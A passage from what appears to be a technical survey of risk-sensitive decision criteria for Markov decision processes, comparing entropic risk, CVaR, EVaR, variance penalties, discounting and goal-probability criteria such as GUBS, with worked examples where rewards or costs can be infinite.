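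*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes the preferences for which the past does not matter. Each transition then has a reward and a positive multiplier, and the utility of a run is the first reward plus the multiplier times the utility of the rest. Exponential utility has this form. If the agent collects r now and Y later, then

1 − b^(−γ(r + Y)) = (1 − b^(−γr)) + b^(−γr) · (1 − b^(−γY)).

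With b = 2 and γ = 1, a reward of 2 counts as ¾, and everything after it counts for a quarter as much. So an exponential utility function discounts later rewards according to how much the agent has already earned, rather than how much time has passed, as in ordinary discounting. The function x/(1 + x) cannot be split into earlier and later rewards in this way.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) considers planners that work backwards from the last step without adding anything to the state. It proves that if the utility depends only on the plain sum of the rewards, such planners can optimise only linear and exponential utilities exactly. This remains true even if the planner stores the whole distribution of future totals for each state, as some learning methods do. Of these utilities, only the risk-averse exponential gives an infinite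 total a finite utility.

### Measures of the worst runs

Tail measures are based on the worst fraction α of runs, where the risk level α is between 0 and 1. Unlike the risk factor γ, α has no unit, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5% of runs whether rewards are in dollars or cents.

The simplest measure that can stay finite is the quantile, known in finance as value-at-risk. Hau and colleagues define it as the largest z for which the total reward falls below z with probability at most α. Let p be the probability that the total is finite. If α is less than p, the total falls below some finite number with probability greater than α, so the quantile is finite. If α is p or more, the quantile is infinite. The quantile of "risk" is 2 when α is below ½ and ∞ otherwise.

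The quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. A strategy that yields 6 units with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise has the same quantile at α = 0.1 as "safe". In *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, Meggendorfer (2022) therefore prefers conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of runs. In this example, half of the worst 10% of runs yield 0 and the other half yield 6, so the strategy's CVaR is 3.

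Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, combines α with entropic risk. In the form that Su and colleagues use, it is

EVaR_α(X) = sup over γ > 0 of ( ERisk_γ(X) + (1/γ) log_b α ),

where "sup" means the highest value that the expression reaches or approaches. The second term is negative for α < 1 and grows in size as γ falls, which stops the agent from simply choosing a tiny γ to get the highest score.

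EVaR is never higher than CVaR, which is never higher than the quantile. For example, the earlier gamble has totals of 1, 2, 4 and 5, each with probability ¼. At α = ½, its quantile is 4, its CVaR is 1.5 and its EVaR is about 1.336. If we replace the 5 with ∞, the quantile and CVaR stay the same, and the EVaR rises to about 1.345.

#### When they are finite

CVaR has an equivalent definition that makes it easy to see when it is finite:

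CVaR_α(X) = sup over z of ( z − (1/α) E[(z − X)₊] ).

Here (z − X)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the total misses the target z, or 0 if it reaches the target. An infinite total never has a shortfall. A finite total X has a shortfall of at least z − X and, for z ≥ 0, at most z. If μ is the mean of the finite part, the average shortfall is therefore between pz − pμ and pz, and the expression in the definition satisfies

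z(1 − p/α) ≤ z − (1/α) E[(z − X)₊] ≤ z(1 − p/α) + pμ/α.

When α > p, the left-hand side grows without limit as z increases, so the CVaR is infinite. When α ≤ p, the right-hand side is at most pμ/α, so the CVaR is finite if μ is. (The mean μ matters only at α = p. For smaller α, the worst runs all have totals below some fixed number.)

For EVaR, we can substitute the earlier formula for entropic risk, with its bonus of (1/γ) log_b(1/p):

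EVaR_α(X) = sup over γ > 0 of ( ERisk_γ(X | X < ∞) + (1/γ) log_b(α/p) ).

If α > p, the last term is positive and tends to ∞ as γ falls to 0. If α ≤ p, the last term is zero or negative, so the EVaR is at most μ. So both measures are finite when α ≤ p and infinite when α > p, provided the finite part has a finite mean.

We can explain the shared threshold by imagining, as with entropic risk, an opponent who changes the probabilities of the runs to lower the average total. For CVaR, the opponent may multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α. For EVaR, the relative entropy of the new probabilities may be at most ln(1/α). To remove the infinite totals, the opponent has to raise the probability of a finite total from p to 1, which multiplies it by 1/p and requires a relative entropy of at least ln(1/p). Each limit allows this exactly when α ≤ p.

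#### The jump from 2 to infinity

The CVaR and EVaR of "risk" are both 2 when α ≤ ½ and infinite when α > ½. The agent therefore prefers "safe" at α = 0.5 and "risk" at α = 0.500001, and no α gives the infinite prize a moderate value.

These measures also don't always assign a higher value to a better chance of infinite reward. At α = 0.05, the original "risk" and the version that leads to s2 90% of the time both score 2, because even the second version yields 2 units in 10% of runs. At α = 0.3, the original still scores 2, but the second version scores ∞. At α = 0.6, both score ∞. Expected reward is the special case α = 1.

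Any measure with two apparently desirable properties must jump in this way. One is the delta property, that adding a fixed amount to every total adds the same amount to the score. The other is that multiplying every total by a positive number multiplies the score by that number, so that units don't matter. Consider a gamble between 0 and ∞. Doubling both outcomes leaves the gamble unchanged, so its score v must satisfy v = 2v, and a non-negative v must therefore be 0 or ∞. "Risk" is the same gamble with 2 added to both outcomes, so its score must be 2 or ∞.

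Entropic risk gives "risk" an intermediate score because it depends on the units of reward. A measure can instead be independent of units if it gives up the delta property. For example, the utility function −1/x values "risk" at 4 and "safe" at 6 in any unit. But it gives a total of 0 a utility of −∞, so any strategy with a positive chance of earning nothing has a value of 0.

#### Why CVaR needs memory

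To maximise CVaR, the agent can fix a target z and then minimise the average shortfall below it. The best action can depend on what the agent has earned so far, because that determines how far it is from the target.

Suppose an agent starts with 0 or 5 units, with equal probability, and then chooses between a sure 3 units and a coin toss for 0 or 8. It wants to maximize CVaR at α = ¾, which is the mean of the worst three quarters of outcomes. The best strategy is to toss the coin after starting with 0 and take the 3 units after starting with 5. This yields a total of 0 in a quarter of runs and 8 in the rest, so the CVaR is 5.33. Always taking the 3 units gives 4.67, and always tossing the coin gives 4.33. Choosing at random without remembering the start never gives more than 4.67.

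The best target here is 8. After the bad start, no choice can take the agent past it, so minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the mean, and the coin toss has the higher mean. After the good start, 3 units are exactly enough to reach it. Baier and colleagues criticise CVaR for making an agent ignore risk in this way once enough has gone wrong.

An agent that maximises CVaR may need a lot of memory. Meggendorfer gives an example in which the agent aims to reach a goal quickly, and runs arrive at a decision point in batches. For early batches the choice doesn't matter, because those runs will finish too soon to be among the slowest fraction α. For late batches the agent should take the route with the lower average time. Only one batch falls partly inside the slowest fraction, and another route is better for it. The agent has to count batches to identify this one, and its position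 in the sequence can grow exponentially with the number of states. Meggendorfer's prototype could still solve several models of moderate size.

A quantile leads to a similar problem. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) considers the chance of missing a target within a fixed number of steps, and solves the problem by adding the remaining target to the state. The resulting strategy is deterministic but depends on the rewards so far. Marthe and colleagues point out that expanding the state this way can make even a small process intractable if its rewards take many different values.

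Several researchers tried adding the current risk level to the state instead of tracking rewards, since the risk level always lies between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues show, using a one-step counterexample with α = ½, that these methods can miss the strategy with the best CVaR, however finely they divide the range of risk levels. The agent should choose its strategy before the opponent changes the probabilities, but the algorithm lets it choose afterwards and so overestimates what the agent can achieve. Methods that track the accumulated reward do not have this problem.

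Another approach is to reapply CVaR at every step, which makes memoryless strategies sufficient again. But the score then depends on the order in which the agent learns things, as well as on the distribution of the total reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that almost all measures built up step by step have this defect, which entropic risk avoids through its tower property.

#### Why EVaR does not

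The agent wants the strategy and γ that maximise ERisk_γ(X) + (1/γ) log_b α, and it can choose them in either order. For each γ, some memoryless deterministic strategy has the highest entropic risk. A model has only finitely many of these strategies, so one of them also has the highest EVaR. This argument works even when infinite totals are possible. Su and colleagues, who assume that the process is transient, use the same idea to compute a nearly optimal strategy by solving the entropic risk problem for finitely many values of γ and keeping the best result.

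In a test of the method, a gambler wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops on reaching 7 units or going broke. At α = 0.2, the gambler never bets. At α = 0.4, the gambler bets 1 unit whenever they have more than 1, and at α = 0.9 they make larger bets and sometimes lose everything.

EVaR therefore needs no more memory than entropic risk, and its risk level is easier to interpret. However, the best γ depends on where the agent starts. If the agent recalculates its EVaR partway through a run, it may get a different γ and prefer a different strategy. This cannot happen with entropic risk, because γ is fixed at the start.

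### Subtracting a penalty for variability

Investors often rank portfolios by the mean return minus a multiple k of the variance. For "risk", both the mean and the variance are infinite, so the difference is undefined. Counting only the first T steps does not help. The total is then 2 or 2T with equal probability, with a mean of T + 1 and a variance of (T − 1)², and the score is

T + 1 − k(T − 1)².

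With k = 1, the score is 2 after one step, −10 after five and −70 after ten, and it tends to −∞ as the loop continues. An agent using this criterion would therefore prefer no reward to a strategy that always yields at least 2 units.

We saw the same flaw with finite totals, where improving the best outcome lowered the score. Baier, Piribauer and Starke explain in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) that an agent with a variance penalty has to minimise its future expected reward once it has earned enough.

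Penalising only deviations below the mean does not solve the problem, because a higher reward on a good run raises the mean and leaves the bad runs further below it. Baier and colleagues prove that for every k there are models in which the best strategy still ends up minimising reward. For "risk", this penalty is half as large as before, but the score still tends to −∞.

The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, grows less quickly than the variance. With this penalty, an agent can always do best by eventually maximising its expected reward, provided that k is at most ½. For larger k, this can fail. But if "risk" leads to s2 with probability q = 1 − p, its score after T steps is

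2 + 2q(T − 1)(1 − 2kp).

For every k up to ½, the last factor is positive whenever q > 0, so the score tends to ∞ and strategies tie wherever they tie under expected reward. For larger k, the score tends to −∞ if p is above 1/(2k). With k = 1, for example, the score tends to −∞ for a strategy with a 40% chance of an infinite total and to ∞ for one with a 60% chance.

Baier and colleagues also consider a penalty for totals below a fixed threshold. This penalty never discourages the agent from earning more, but the score still includes the mean, so it is infinite whenever q > 0.

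### Changing the sum

Discounting keeps every total finite by giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor λ, and the first reward counted in full, the expected discounted rewards are

- "risk": 2 + λ/(1 − λ)
- "safe": 2 + 4λ

"Risk" is better when 1/(1 − λ) > 4, that is, when λ > ¾. At λ = 0.5, "risk" scores 3 and "safe" scores 4. At λ = 0.9, "risk" scores 11 and "safe" scores 5.6.

If "risk" leads to s2 with probability q, it has the higher discounted value when λ is above 1 − q/2. The threshold is 0.55 for q = 0.9 and 0.9999995 for q = 0.000001. Discounting gives each chance of infinite reward its own finite value. It also ranks a loop with larger rewards above one with smaller rewards.

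However, discounting makes the agent care about when rewards arrive. At λ = 0.9, it prefers 1 unit now to 1,000 units after 100 steps, because the later reward counts as only 0.027. This may be reasonable for money, since money earned early can collect interest. But if the rewards count delivered packets or completed tasks, and only their number matters, the discounted total doesn't measure that number.

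A fixed horizon, which ignores all later rewards, has a similar effect. As we saw, "risk" has the higher expected reward once more than five steps count. If the chance of reaching s2 is one in a million, more than 2,000,001 steps must count.

Neither change makes it easy to use an arbitrary utility function. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) proves that maximising the expected utility of discounted reward is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of utility functions, so there is probably no fast general method.

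Optimizing entropic risk can also require more than a memoryless strategy when we apply it to something other than the plain sum. With discounting, as we saw, the best action can depend on the time. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that depend on how often the agent visits each state, such as dividing its time evenly between three rooms. An agent with such an objective may have to remember where it has been.

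#### Average reward per step

The long-run average reward is 1 for "risk", which ends up earning 2 per step with probability 1/2, and 0 for "safe". A reward that the agent earns only once doesn't affect this average, so "risk" ranks higher however large the single reward in s4 is.

Average reward can compare strategies whose total reward is certain to be infinite. Suppose one loop gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 100. They tie under entropic risk, and under any other criterion that depends only on the total, but their average rewards are 1 and 100. An agent that uses entropic risk could therefore use average reward to break ties between strategies that guarantee an infinite total.

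Average reward ignores risk, though. A 1% chance of the loop that pays 100 and a 99% chance of nothing has the same average as the certain loop that pays 1. Entropic risk is infinite for the certain loop but, with b = 2 and γ = 1, about 0.014 for the gamble.

We can make the criterion more cautious by applying CVaR to the average reward of each run. A run of "Risk" has an average of 2 or 0, so at α = ¾ the strategy's score is (¼ · 2)/¾ = 2/3. The score is finite for every α. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that memoryless deterministic strategies are enough to maximise it, so we needed memory earlier only because we applied CVaR to the total reward.

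#### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Discounting and average reward are closely related. When λ is close to 1, the discounted reward of a memoryless strategy is approximately

g/(1 − λ) + h,

where g is the average reward per step and h, called the bias, measures what the strategy earns in addition to that average. "Risk" has g = 1 and h = 1, while "safe" has g = 0 and h = 6. As *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains, a strategy that is best for every λ close enough to 1 has the highest average reward and, among the strategies with that average, the highest bias.

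This order breaks many of the ties that the average leaves. For example, an extra 1,000,000 on the unlucky branch of "risk" leaves g at 1 but raises h from 1 to 500,001. However, like the order that compares q first and then the finite part, it ranks any chance of unending reward above every finite sum. A one-in-a-billion chance of a loop that gives a reward of 0.01 per step therefore outranks 6 units for certain.

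### The criteria side by side

The table covers non-negative rewards and gives the scores of the two strategies in the four-state example. The last column lists what an agent may have to remember, besides its current state, to follow a best strategy.

| Criterion | Finite for a memoryless strategy when | "Risk" against "safe" | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total reward | q = 0 | ∞ against 6 | None |
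| Entropic risk (b = 2, γ = 1) | p > 0 | 3 against 6 | None |
| Certainty equivalent for √x or log(1 + x) | q = 0 | ∞ against 6 | Reward so far |
| Certainty equivalent for x/(1 + x) | p > 0 | 5 against 6 | Reward so far |
| Quantile | α < p | 2 against 6 if α < ½, otherwise ∞ against 6 | Reward so far |
| CVaR | α ≤ p | 2 against 6 if α ≤ ½, otherwise ∞ against 6 | Reward so far |
| EVaR | α ≤ p | 2 against 6 if α ≤ ½, otherwise ∞ against 6 | None |
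| Mean minus variance | q = 0 | Undefined for "risk", 6 for "safe" | Reward so far |
| Expected discounted reward | Always | "Risk" wins if λ > ¾ | None |
| Expected reward over T steps | Always | "Risk" wins if T > 5 | Number of steps so far |
| Average reward per step | Always | 1 against 0 | None |

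## When the infinite outcome is a cost

Entropic risk can stay finite when there is a chance of infinite reward because an infinite total adds 0 to the average of b^(−γX). An infinite cost does the opposite. If C is the total cost of a run, then X = −C, and the entropic risk is

ERisk(−C) = −(1/γ) log_b E[b^(γC)].

If C is infinite with any positive probability, the average is infinite and the score is −∞.

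If the numbers in the four-state example are costs instead of rewards, "Safe" costs 6 and scores −6. "Risk" costs 2 or ∞ and scores −∞, whether it leads to s2 nine times out of ten or once in a million. A smaller γ doesn't change this, because the average is infinite for every positive γ. So for costs, entropic risk produces the same ties as the expectation.

We also can't avoid the problem by adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative. Runs that reach a goal sooner would collect the constant fewer times, so the agent would gain by delaying. If the agent also kept receiving the constant in the goal state, every total would be infinite.

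### An infinite score without an infinite cost

With costs, the score can be −∞ even when the total cost is certain to be finite. In an example from Liu and Koenig, an agent has two strategies for reaching a goal. Each succeeds with probability 1/2 per step, but the first costs 1 per step and the second costs 2, so their expected total costs are 2 and 4. The first strategy costs less for any number of attempts, so every sensible criterion should prefer it.

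Liu and Koenig use the utility function −(1/2)^w, where w is the total reward. This is our exponential utility with b = 2 and γ = 1, apart from a constant. The agent needs exactly t steps with probability (1/2)^t, so the average utilities are

- cost 1 per step: −(½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + …) = −(1 + 1 + 1 + …) = −∞
- cost 2 per step: −(½ · 4 + ¼ · 16 + ⅛ · 64 + …) = −(2 + 4 + 8 + …) = −∞

The two strategies tie although both reach the goal with probability 1.

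To see when this happens, consider a loop that costs c per step and in which the agent stays with probability s after each step. It pays exactly t times with probability s^(t−1)(1 − s), so

E[b^(γC)] = (1 − s) b^(γc) · (1 + s·b^(γc) + (s·b^(γc))² + …).

This geometric series has a finite sum exactly when

s·b^(γc) < 1, or equivalently γ < (1/c) log_b(1/s).

The probability of a long stay falls exponentially with its length, but the weight the agent gives to its cost rises exponentially, so the average is finite only if the probability falls faster. The expectation is finite in either case, because the total cost grows only in proportion to time.

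In Liu and Koenig's example, s = 1/2 and b = 2, so γ must be below 1 for the cheaper strategy and below 1/2 for the dearer one. A smaller γ therefore separates them:

| Risk factor γ | Score at cost 1 per step | Score at cost 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 0.5 | −2.54 | −∞ |
| 0.25 | −2.21 | −5.09 |
| 0.1 | −2.07 | −4.32 |

However, no positive γ is small enough for every process, since a loop can be arbitrarily expensive or hard to leave.

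Su and colleagues test a loop that costs 0.2 per step and continues with probability 0.9. Its expected total cost is 2. With b = e, the loop's score falls as γ rises and reaches −∞ at γ ≈ 0.53. If the process never stops but has a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is also 2, but this total is certain, so the score is −2 for every γ. A modeller who uses the discount factor to represent random stopping would therefore miss all of the risk that the stopping creates.

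### Risk aversion and bounded utility pull apart

A risk-seeking agent can use the exponential utility b^(γX), with γ > 0. For costs this is b^(−γC), which lies between 0 and 1, so an infinite cost now adds 0 to the average. Liu and Koenig collect the conditions under which the best achievable utility is finite:

| | Risk-averse exponential utility | Risk-seeking exponential utility |
|---|---|---|
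| Rewards of zero or more | Always | If every strategy has a finite utility from every state |
| Costs only | If at least one strategy has a finite utility from every state | Always |

The protection we found in the top left cell for rewards moves to the bottom right for costs, where few people would want it. If the numbers in the four-state example are costs, a risk-seeking agent with b = 2 and γ = 1 scores "risk" at log₂(½ · ¼) = −3 and "safe" at −6, so it chooses "risk" even though that strategy has an infinite cost half of the time.

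Other bounded utility functions have a similar drawback. Each further unit of cost lowers a risk-averse agent's utility by at least as much as the one before, so the utility has no lower bound. An agent that gives an infinite cost a finite utility must therefore be risk-seeking over some range of costs. Rewards do not create this conflict, because a utility function can level off as the reward grows and still be risk-averse throughout.

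The tail measures don't resolve the conflict either. Runs with an infinite cost are always among the worst, so CVaR and EVaR are −∞ at every α whenever such runs have positive probability. A quantile is finite if the probability of these runs is below α, but only because it doesn't depend on how large their costs are.

EVaR can handle loops with negative rewards that the agent is certain to leave, because it takes the best value over all γ, and some γ is small enough to satisfy the loop condition. CVaR reapplied at every step can fail on such loops, as Su and colleagues show in a counterexample to an earlier published theorem. Suppose a loop gives a reward of −1 per step and the agent stays with probability at least α. At each step, the imaginary opponent behind CVaR can multiply the probability of staying by up to 1/α, which is enough to raise it to 1. Under these altered probabilities the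 agent never leaves, so the score is −∞.

### Rewards and costs in the same process

When a process has both positive and negative rewards, even the limit of the T-step scores may not exist. Liu and Koenig give an example with two states, A and B, and a final loop. From A, the agent receives −1 and moves to B or to the loop with equal probability. From B, it either receives −1 and returns to A or receives 0 and enters the loop, again with equal probability. In the loop, it receives 1 per step forever.

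The agent reaches the loop with probability 1, and its total reward is then infinite. But after T steps there is still a 2^(−T) chance that it has only moved between A and B, for a total reward of −T. With b = 2 and γ = 1, this case contributes 2^(−T) · 2^T = 1 to the average of b^(−γX). If the agent starts in A, the average approaches 7/3 for even T and 8/3 for odd T. The T-step score therefore keeps alternating between about −1.22 and −1.42 instead of approaching the entropic risk of the endless run, which is ∞, as it would if all rewards were non-negative.

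The usual condition is that expected gains and expected losses are not both infinite. It doesn't exclude this example, because the expected losses are finite. Liu and Koenig therefore require a stronger condition, that for every strategy and starting state, either the expected gains or the average of b^(γ · losses) is finite. They prove that the limit then exists for memoryless strategies and conjecture that it exists for all others.

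Su and colleagues avoid endless rewards by assuming that the process is transient, so every run ends with probability 1. Their scores can still be −∞ because of costly loops, and they generalise the loop condition to processes with many states. For a given memoryless strategy, they build a matrix with one row and one column for each state other than the final one. The entry for a move from state i to state j is

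(probability of the move) · b^(−γ · reward of the move).

The t-th power of this matrix gives the weights of all paths of t steps. These weights tend to zero as t grows exactly when the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The strategy's score is then finite from every state. For a single costly state, the matrix is the number s·b^(γc).

The general condition also shows how rewards can offset costs. Suppose the agent alternates between two states with rewards r₁ and r₂, and continues with probabilities s₁ and s₂. The spectral radius is below 1 when

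s₁ · s₂ · b^(−γ(r₁ + r₂)) < 1.

Only the sum of the two rewards matters, so a cycle with a reward of −3 in one state and +3 in the other is harmless at every γ. In Liu and Koenig's example, the matrix for A and B has a spectral radius of exactly 1, which is why the T-step averages do not converge.

If the best achievable score is above −∞, memoryless deterministic strategies are again enough, and the optimality equation has only one solution. To prove both results, Su and colleagues cannot use the simple argument for non-negative rewards, because the T-step averages may now go up and down. They first count only the runs that have ended after T steps. This estimate is too optimistic, but it never rises as T grows, so it converges. The limit determines a memoryless strategy whose T-step values converge to the same limit from below.

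The same optimistic start gives a working algorithm, and a linear program also finds the best strategy. Policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a given strategy, is less convenient because it needs an initial strategy with a finite score, and Su and colleagues have no practical way of finding one.

Their gambling test, described under EVaR, includes a small loss because going broke counts as −1. The gambler starts with 1 to 7 units, each equally likely. In 7,000 simulated games with α = 0.4, the gambler always ended with 1 or 7 units. The chance of ending with 7 is about 74% by the standard formula for such games. With α = 0.7 or 0.9, the games ended at −1 or 7, so the gambler accepted the risk of ruin.

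### When no strategy is certain to reach the goal

Transience excludes a common kind of infinite cost. In a stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a cost, and the agent tries to reach a goal with the lowest expected total cost. The standard theory assumes that some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1, and that every strategy that might not reach it has an infinite expected cost from some state. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) still makes both assumptions.

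The first assumption fails if the agent may enter a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado) gives the example of someone who has to reach an airport by 11 pm. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, and doing nothing with probability 0. If missing the deadline leads to a state that costs 1 per step forever, all three choices have an infinite expected cost and an entropic risk of −∞ for every γ.

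Assigning zero cost to the dead end makes expected costs finite, but they can be misleading. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) describes a process in which one strategy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 at an expected cost of 1.1. Another earns a reward of 1 at the start but then reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.05. Its expected cost is −0.9, so minimising expected cost selects it.

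#### Maximising the goal probability

The simplest alternative is to ignore costs and maximise the probability of reaching the goal. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), a paper on learning such strategies, illustrates the strength and weakness of this criterion. It ranks an action that reaches the goal with probability 3/4 above one that reaches it with probability 1/2, even though neither is certain to succeed. But it ranks two actions equally if both are certain to reach the goal, even when one takes a single step and the other goes through a long chain of states.

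#### Goal probability first, cost second

Teichteil-Königsbuch breaks ties among the strategies with the highest goal probability by choosing the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that reach the goal. This average is finite for every memoryless strategy with some chance of success, because it excludes runs that fail.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, propose the same order for cases where failure is infinitely bad, such as a fatal accident on Mount Everest. They compute the best strategy in two stages. The first finds the highest goal probability P(i) from each state i and discards every action that doesn't attain it. The second removes the dead ends and replaces the probability of moving from i to j by

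(old probability) · P(j) / P(i).

This is the probability of the move given that the agent eventually reaches the goal. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with P = 0.8 and one with P = 0.4. Then P(i) = 0.6, and the new probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Every state in the new process has a path to the goal, so a standard algorithm can find a memoryless deterministic strategy that minimises the cost.

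This order resembles the two-part order for rewards, which compares q first and then the finite part, and it has the same weakness. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) compares a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 and one that reaches it with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The order always selects the first. The amount spent on runs that fail also has no effect on the ranking.

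#### A finite penalty for giving up

Another approach is to assign a finite penalty D to failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a regular flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the ticket price, so the regular flight is the sensible choice.

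Charging D only at dead ends has an odd consequence. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from this state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which is more than the cost of being in a dead end already. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state for a payment of D. The optimality equation becomes

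J(i) = min{ D, min over actions of (cost of the action + average J of the next state) }.

Giving up works like an extra action that leads to the goal at cost D. Every state then has a way to reach the goal with probability 1, so the standard theory applies again.

For any process, there is a threshold above which every D leads to the same best strategies as putting goal probability first. Below the threshold, the agent can be indifferent between options with very different risks of failure. Kolobov and colleagues set D = 4 and compare a route that costs 3 and always reaches the goal with an action that costs 1 and fails half of the time. The action costs 1 + ½ · 4 = 3 on average, so the two options tie.

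They have no general method for finding the threshold. On 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of D = 500 was large enough to give a strategy that was best by both criteria. Solving with a penalty was at least ten times faster than the two-stage search, and raising D to 500 million slowed it by a factor of at most 1.5.

The right penalty depends on the scale of the costs. In Freire and Delgado's comparison, if the agent incurs the full cost of its strategy before it learns whether it has failed, the first strategy costs 1,000 + 0.10D on average and the second costs 1 + 0.11D. The agent then prefers the first only if D is above 99,900. If the strategies themselves cost ten times as much, D must be above 999,000. No single D makes the agent prefer the strategy more likely to reach the goal in every process, and Freire and Delgado prove that no single discount factor does either.

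#### GUBS

Freire and Delgado's own criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), adds a fixed bonus K for reaching the goal to a bounded utility for the total cost C:

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) otherwise.

The function u is bounded and falls as the cost rises. We set its lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. If K is above 1, every run that reaches the goal has a higher utility than every run that doesn't.

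This priority applies to single runs. Between strategies, the agent can still trade goal probability against cost, but only within limits. Let P and P′ be the goal probabilities of two strategies, with P′ lower than P. The first strategy has an average utility of at least K·P. The second does best if its successful runs cost almost nothing, and because runs that never reach the goal have an infinite cost and a utility of 0, its average is at most (1 + K)P′. The agent can therefore prefer the second strategy only if

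P′/P > K/(1 + K).

With P = 0.90 and P′ = 0.89, this rules out the second strategy for any K above 89, whatever the costs. For a smaller K, the choice depends on u. If u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the agent prefers the first strategy (0.90 at a cost of 1,000) only if 0.01K exceeds 0.89 · e^(−0.1), or K is above about 80.5. If all costs are ten times as high, the threshold falls to about 32.7.

| Criterion | When it prefers 0.90 at cost 1,000 to 0.89 at cost 1 |
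|---|---|
| Expected cost, if the dead end keeps charging | Never; the strategies tie at ∞ |
| Entropic risk, if the dead end keeps charging | Never; the strategies tie at −∞ |
| Goal probability, with or without cost second | Always |
| Finite penalty D | If D > 99,900 |
| GUBS with u(C) = e^(−0.1C) | If K > 80.5 |

Crispino and colleagues describe this guarantee with a number α between 0 and 1. A criterion has α-strong priority if it prefers one strategy to another only when the first has at least α times the goal probability of the second. Putting probability first satisfies this with α = 1. GUBS can satisfy it for any α below 1 with a suitable K, while a finite penalty guarantees only α = 0. In the airport example, α = 0.998 permits leaving now or in two hours but rules out doing nothing, and K = 499 is enough to guarantee this α by the bound above.

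GUBS has the drawback we should expect from its bounded utility, which is that the function e^(−0.1C) is risk-seeking. Among runs that reach the goal, it ranks a coin toss between costs of 0 and 200 above any sure cost of more than 7. Freire and Delgado called the function risk-averse in 2017, but *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) correctly classes it as risk-seeking.

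The best strategy may also depend on how much the agent has already paid. If it has paid k so far, then its average utility from its current state is

e^(−0.1k) · (average of e^(−0.1 · future cost)) + K · (goal probability).

Past costs shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, so they don't cancel as they do under entropic risk. The more the agent has paid, the less further costs matter to it. With K = 1, an agent that has paid nothing chooses the 0.89 strategy at a cost of 1. Once it has paid 44, it would rather pay a further 1,000 for the extra percentage point. This looks like the sunk cost fallacy, and it is hard to defend unless large costs become indistinguishable.

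The computation stays finite because, as Freire and colleagues prove, the agent can follow a memoryless strategy once its accumulated cost is high enough. This strategy maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and breaks ties by the exponential utility of cost. For lower accumulated costs, they work backwards through the possible values. Crispino and colleagues add a tree search that chooses one action at a time, for agents that cannot compute a complete strategy before they start.

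### The river experiments

Freire and Delgado tested these trade-offs on a river, modelled as a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long. The agent starts on one bank near a waterfall and wants to reach the other bank. It can swim across, but at each step the current may carry it one square towards the waterfall, which is a dead end. Walking to a bridge at the far end and back along the other side has a total cost of 201 and no risk, so any criterion that puts goal probability first selects this route, however weak the current.

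With u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and K = 1, GUBS reached the goal with a probability above 0.96 at all three strengths of the current tested, although the bound guarantees only 0.5. When the current was strongest, the penalty and discounting criteria were more likely than GUBS to reach the goal for the same average cost. The gap narrowed when u fell more slowly with cost, which made the agent closer to risk-neutral.

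In the 2019 version, the agent has a 1% chance of falling in at each step along the bank, so no strategy is certain to succeed. Freire and colleagues compared GUBS, again with K = 1, with a strategy that puts goal probability first and breaks ties by exponential utility:

| Length of the river | Goal probability first | GUBS |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.921 at an average cost of 47.8 | 0.917 at 38.7 |
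| 100 | 0.961 at an average cost of 94.0 | 0.959 at 61.6 |

The averages cover only the runs that reach the goal. On the longer river, GUBS lowered the probability of reaching the goal by 0.2 percentage points and cut the average cost by about a third. Most people would probably accept that if failure meant a lost parcel, though perhaps not if it meant a drowned swimmer. The experiment cannot settle which K is right, because K represents how much the goal is worth.

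### Penalties and thresholds in 2026

Recent work mostly uses simpler criteria than GUBS. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) plans routes for a robot that may slip sideways into shelves or moving obstacles. Hitting a moving obstacle leads to a crash state with a known, finite penalty, and a run that takes too long incurs a timeout penalty. Together, the two penalties keep every expected cost finite.

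Another option is to set a minimum goal probability and minimise cost among the strategies that meet it. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that must reach a target without entering a forbidden region. From states where no strategy meets the threshold, the agent prioritises raising the probability. A threshold is easier to explain than K or D, but a small increase in it can raise the cost sharply. With a threshold of 0.89, the agent in Freire and Delgado's comparison incurs a cost of 1. With a threshold of 0.895, it has to choose between the two strategies at random with equal probability, and its average cost rises to 500.5 if each strategy costs the same whether it succeeds or fails.

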